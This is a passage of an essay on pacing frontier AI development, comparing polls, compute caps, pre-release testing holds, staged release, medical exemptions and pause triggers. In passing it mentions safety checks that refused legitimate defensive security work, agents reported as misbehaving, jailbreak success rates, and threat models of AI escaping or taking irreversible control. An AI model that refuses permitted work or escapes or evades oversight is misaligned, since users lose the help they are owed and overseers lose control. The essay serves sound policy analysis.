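This is a serious objection, but consent usually matters more for imposing a danger than for declining to accept one. A man who needs a kidney hasn't agreed to die without it, yet we don't take one from a healthy stranger. The comparison favours caution too much, because the stranger gets nothing from the operation, whereas the people whom AI endangers might also live longer. Governments also expose people to some risks, such as traffic, without asking each of them, which is a reason to ask for a majority instead of unanimity, as Häggström does. His rule could also favour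 speed, because he would have to drop his objection about consent if most of the world understood the danger and voted to launch.

No such vote exists, and the closest substitute is opinion polling.

### What people choose when pollsters name the price

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports on a February 2026 survey in which 63% of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, and 2% said it was too slow. The question didn't mention any disadvantage to slowing down, so the results don't show how many people would accept one.

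Other polls do include a trade-off between safety and speed. In a nationally representative Gallup survey from 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, according to Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. That group was founded to warn that America is losing its technological lead, so it had little reason to want this result.

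Two polls asked voters to weigh caution in AI development against competition with China. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). However, few people like to reject an option described as careful. Change Research stated the tradeoff more bluntly in an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters, and a majority still wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

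These voters do care about China. In an earlier Change Research survey, most wanted to keep America's lead, though they may prefer a different way of doing it. When the AI Policy Institute (2025) asked in January 2025 how America should stay ahead, 45% chose export controls and security requirements, while 25% chose subsidies and less regulation.

Raising the subject of China can considerably increase support for developing AI quickly, though in one poll it didn't produce a majority. America's New Majority Project (2024) asked whether people preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limit its development. About 19% chose speed. After the pollsters asked them to consider China becoming the world leader, 33% chose speed and 50% still wanted limits.

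The alternative a poll offers can matter even more. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels in June 2026. It asked about banning AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, and about banning local data centres.

| Proposed ban | Alternative offered | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| More powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
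| More powerful AI | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with AI safety and other rules | 38% | 47% |

When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose to ban more powerful AI, but only 21% did when they could also choose regulation. A campaigner on either side could truthfully quote just the figure that suits them. Most of the 63% apparently want rules, and choose a ban when the only alternative is no rules at all. The institute itself favours regulation, and its "no regulation" option was easy to reject because it left all responsibility for illegal uses with the users.

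Polls fall well short of what Häggström asks for. A poll of Americans represents only about 4% of the world's population. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries whether AI requires regulation. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. But support for regulation doesn't show that people are willing to wait for a cure.

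The answers may also be poorly informed. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans which country was more advanced in AI. Among men, 31% said China and 18% said the United States. Among women, 41% said China and 7% said the United States. Nearly all the evidence on frontier models suggests that the United States is ahead. People who learned this might feel it was safe to slow down, or might decide that the lead was worth protecting.

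The questions quoted here also leave out patients. Many people would probably reject a two-year delay if a pollster said only that it would lead to 3.7 million deaths. Many would probably accept one if told only that it would lower the risk of human extinction from 10% to 9%, which would save 82 million people on average. Both descriptions could be true of the same delay, so a fair poll would have to give both numbers.

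## Comparing the options between full deployment and a full stop

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, far fewer people chose to ban more powerful AI when they could choose safety standards instead. Speeches about delay seldom mention such an alternative. People who make the humanitarian argument usually compare releasing AI at full speed with withholding it, and those who make the race argument compare racing with standing still. Some supporters of a ban likewise treat recklessness as the only alternative.

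Few people who use the word "pacing" say what they would do. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that opponents therefore attack plans nobody has made, while supporters promise benefits that might never arrive. At least six policies fall between full deployment and a full stop, and a government could combine several of them.

### Slow frontier training and keep using existing models

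A company can postpone its next model while people keep using the current ones. Anthropic did this when it moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November 2026 to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that customers still got new products in the meantime, as Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

The delay probably also postponed future models by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's researchers kept working. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it pushed dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. If he is roughly right, neither critics counting lost cures nor Anthropic claiming slower progress towards danger can use the full six weeks. Anthropic did get six more weeks to protect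 its model weights from theft.

A less noticed part of Amodei's plan may do more. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Customers could use the model during the wait, so they would lose little at first. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, while a 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

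Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check any of this. Tech Trenches notes that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start training and only Anthropic decides when to resume, but accepts that the delay was real because the company had also disclosed it to investors. Anthropic was also progressing very quickly before it slowed down. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old rate.

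### Cap the computing power used for research

A government could limit the share of a company's computing power used to make models more capable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish most of their safety research. They would then have little reason to disguise a commercial breakthrough as safety work, because competitors could read it.

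No government has tried this. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement by AI, by about a year. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing power spent on capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. Hospitals and drug laboratories could then use existing models more than they do now. This weakens the claim that slowing frontier development must take AI away from patients, although somebody would have to pay for the extra use.

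The size of the delay is very uncertain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth of computing power also halves growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. If that length were doubling every four months, it would instead double every eight. But the model assumes that AI can't speed up its own progress through better software alone, and many people fear that it can. Rodriguez compares a cap to rationing a car's fuel, which works only until engineers build a more efficient engine.

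Of the options short of a full stop, a cap lets a rival catch up the most. AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. That would be enough time for a temporary cap, but not for one that lasts until every safety problem is solved.

### Hold finished models back for testing

One option lets companies train any model they like but requires them to test it before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets companies give security agencies up to 30 days' early access to their most cyber-capable models. The scheme is voluntary, and the government can't use it to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described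 a framework that amounted to licensing in practice. The administration hadn't published it, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

Companies have also held models back by choice. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic kept Mythos from general release between February and June 2026, and that Amodei said this had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Amodei had a reason to stress the loss, but his statement is one of the few direct reports of how much a company loses by holding a model back.

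Testing is cheap. Astral Codex Ten estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test frontier models, have yearly budgets of about $5 million and $15 million, a small fraction of the cost of a training run. Monitoring costs more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the use being monitored.

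A hold doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, as ChinaTalk points out, so it does little to prevent a model from causing harm inside the company. But because of drafting, in which rivals progress faster by following the leader, a hold may preserve more of the American lead than a cap would.

### Release to selected users first

A company can also release a model in stages, beginning with people it trusts. Anthropic restricted Mythos to around 50 organisations, while OpenAI had a broader programme for vetted security workers, according to Dataconomy (2026).

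OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is the most detailed example. OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so it separated access for ordinary use from access for hacking. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited group of organisations got the model first, with paying customers to follow within days. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work at first. OpenAI would later widen that access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

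The restrictions harmed some of the people they were meant to protect. OpenAI warned that its safety checks could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. Earlier models already had this problem. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders often got refusals, which led OpenAI to offer some of them a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

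In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so only about a fifth as many attempts got through. But people can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made five would have a 36% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts, which should make repeated attempts harder.

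A similar programme for vetted laboratories could have spared cancer researchers the limits Anthropic put on Fable 5's answers about biology, provided the vetting was quick and didn't favour famous institutions.

### Exempt or speed up medical tools

A law on frontier models can exempt narrow medical tools, which the FDA already regulates, and can also help those tools reach patients faster.

Makers of medical AI often want to improve an approved program by retraining it on new data. A significant change normally needs a new review, and the FDA aims to complete the most common kind of review in 90 days. Since December 2022, the law has let companies submit a "predetermined change control plan" for approval in advance. The plan describes what the company will change, how it will test each change, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those updates without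 another application, but it has to go back to the FDA for anything outside the plan.

For example, the maker of a mammography program might promise to retrain it for new scanners and release the update only if it finds at least as many cancers as the current version in a fixed set of test images. Patients could then get the update about three months sooner, but whether they benefit depends on the test. The newer mammography program described earlier could have passed this one, even though it was no better with interval cancers.

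Expanded access helps patients who can't wait for a drug to be approved. A doctor can ask to use an unapproved drug if the patient has a serious or life-threatening illness, has no satisfactory alternative and can't join a trial. The possible benefit must justify the risk, and the treatment mustn't interfere with the drug's trials. In 2017 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the FDA had allowed 99% of nearly 5,800 requests over four years. But the company must also agree to supply the drug, and it may have little to spare.

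A company could offer something similar with an AI model it was holding back. It could run the model on its own computers for a hospital with a dying patient, and a doctor could check the answer. Unlike a drug company, it would see every request and could end access at any time.

### Pause when a stated danger sign appears

A company or government can say in advance what would trigger a pause, instead of choosing a date for one. OpenAI's safety framework did this for hacking. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that its Astra model had reached the framework's "critical" level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

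OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept its largest run on hold until 28 August. So a company can stop for a stated reason and start again, even when a valuable product is almost ready. But OpenAI paused after the attack, not before it, and it alone decided when its safeguards were good enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions by companies.

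A legal version would have outside experts judge whether a company could continue. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks this could fail in two ways. Companies might wait until they can see the danger before slowing down, and by then it could be too late. And because nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, commercial pressure could reduce the experts' approval to a formality.

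Any risk threshold also has to be set carefully, because small monthly risks add up. In an example from AI Futures Project, each frontier company may run a risk of about 1% a month that AI takes irreversible control. If three companies each ran that risk, the total would reach 40% in about 17 months. That would still be lower than the 75% risk the example assumes at full speed.

### The options side by side

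In this table, "measured" means someone observed the result, "estimated" means it comes from a model or calculation, and "guessed" means it is only a judgement.

| Option | Benefits postponed | Ground given to a rival | Risk reduced or information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None (guessed) | None (guessed) | We learn about faults from use, sometimes too late (measured) |
| Delay the next training run by six weeks | A few days for what only future models can do (estimated) | A few days (estimated) | A few days' delay to dangerous capabilities, and six weeks of security work (estimated) |
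| Cap research at 15% of computing power | About a year for what only future models can do; existing models may reach more people (estimated) | Up to a year, less if China depends on American models (estimated) | About a year for safety work (estimated) |
| Hold finished models for testing | At most the length of the hold (estimated) | Little real ability, if the rival learns from released models (estimated) | Testers found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws (measured) |
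| Release to selected users first | Days for most Astra customers, longer for security workers (estimated) | Little (guessed) | Fewer people can misuse the strongest functions, and early users report faults (guessed) |
| Exempt medical tools and speed up updates | None, and perhaps 90 days gained per update (estimated) | None (guessed) | Trials show what some tools do, but catastrophic risk hardly changes (measured for some tools) |
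| Pause at a danger sign | At least two weeks for some of OpenAI's training (measured) | A few weeks (guessed) | Large only if the sign appears in time (guessed) |
| Stop all frontier development | Everything that only new models can do (guessed) | The whole lead in about a year, if America stops alone (estimated) | No new American frontier models, though theft and existing models remain dangers (guessed) |

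Several of the estimates come from AI Futures Project or its writers. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much a small delay achieves. But the estimates depend on forecasts of when AI will automate research, and those forecasts could be off by years.

On this evidence, the strongest combination is probably to hold back new models for testing, give vetted researchers early access and exempt medical tools. This gives rivals little chance to catch up and keeps most present-day benefits, but it does much less than a compute cap to address dangers that arise during training.

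### A six-month hold from start to finish

Suppose a company finishes a new model on 1 January, and a law bars the company from releasing it until 1 July. The law will also apply to later models. Existing models stay in use, and the FDA keeps approving medical tools as usual.

The senator from the earlier example says this will kill 31 million people. The cost-of-delay formula reduced his figure to 930,000, assuming patients wait 0.15 years longer. To see how much of that remains, we can guess that existing models provide a fifth of the benefit, new medical tools three-tenths, and the delayed frontier models half.

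| Part of the senator's claim | Deaths | Does the hold cause them? |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths AI couldn't prevent, or wouldn't have prevented any sooner | About 30 million | No |
| Deaths that existing models would prevent | 186,000 | No, because people can still use them |
| Deaths that new medical tools would prevent | 279,000 | No, because they are exempt |
| Deaths that only the new frontier models would prevent | 465,000 | Yes |

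About 1.5% of the claimed loss remains, which is still 465,000 people. Most of them would die years later because a treatment reached them too late.

The government could reduce the loss further by letting vetted drug laboratories use the model from January. If their work accounted for half of the remaining benefit, the loss would fall to about 230,000. It would halve again if most models passed their tests early and the average hold lasted three months.

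With no early access and no early release, the 465,000 deaths are about one in 18,000 of the people now alive. On the person-affecting view, the hold is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than one in 18,000. That is a small reduction, but a hold doesn't automatically achieve it. A hold has no option value if nobody runs useful tests, and if the main danger is a model escaping before release, six more months in the company's data centre could even add to the risk.

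As in the drafting example, America would probably keep most of its real lead over China, though some customers might switch to Chinese models during the hold.

### Where the middle options could fail

The most questionable guess is that frontier models would provide only half of the benefit, since they may speed up medicine themselves by designing drugs or building better narrow tools. If their share were nine-tenths and patients waited the full six months, the hold would lead to 2.8 million deaths instead of 465,000, and the break-even reduction in risk would rise to about one in 2,900.

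The hold would be a good time to find out. The company could give the new model to half of a group of drug laboratories, chosen at random, while the rest kept the old one. If the laboratories with the new model produced many more compounds that passed later laboratory and animal tests, that would be a strong reason to give medical researchers new models early. If the two groups did about equally well, the senator's claim would be even weaker. The experiment wouldn't measure lives saved, but it could give an answer in a year or two instead of a decade.

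A company might abuse an exemption by calling a general-purpose model a medical tool because some doctors use it, or by training its next frontier model under the heading of cancer research. Anthropic's 14-day rule already has an exemption for safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself what counts. It would be safer to exempt a program only for the medical task the FDA has approved, and to let auditors inspect a random sample of exempt work. If much of that work turned out to have little to do with patients, the government should narrow the exemption.

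Limits can also outlast the reason for them. In the 1980s, when no test could reliably detect recent HIV infections, the FDA barred men who had sex with men from ever giving blood. Blood banks had much better tests by about 2000, but the lifetime ban lasted until 2015. A limit on AI should therefore come with written conditions for lifting it. We could then see whether officials lifted it once those conditions were met or kept adding new ones.

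A limit on computing power can lead to a dangerous jump in AI capabilities later, but AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that this happens only if the limit ends abruptly and developers can quickly catch up to where they would have been. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* prefers caps that rise over time, or taxes that officials can adjust. Measuring how fast a laboratory improves after a short trial limit ends would show how serious the danger of a sudden jump is.

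The last objection comes from people who want to go much further. Larsen and Dean think even the extra year their cap might provide would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to negotiate something more durable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years and an agreement with China. thezvi adds that tests and audits may lack enforcement, and that outside evaluators haven't received all the access the companies promised.

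These critics could be right, and trying the weaker measures first could teach a government a lot. Parrack reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. If such incidents became rarer as models grew more capable, and evaluators with full access could explain why, partial measures would look adequate. If the incidents continued, or a year of extra safety work left experts no better at telling a safe model from a dangerous one, the case for a longer stop would be much stronger. But someone who thinks the next model could itself cause a catastrophe can't accept this test, because we might not survive it.
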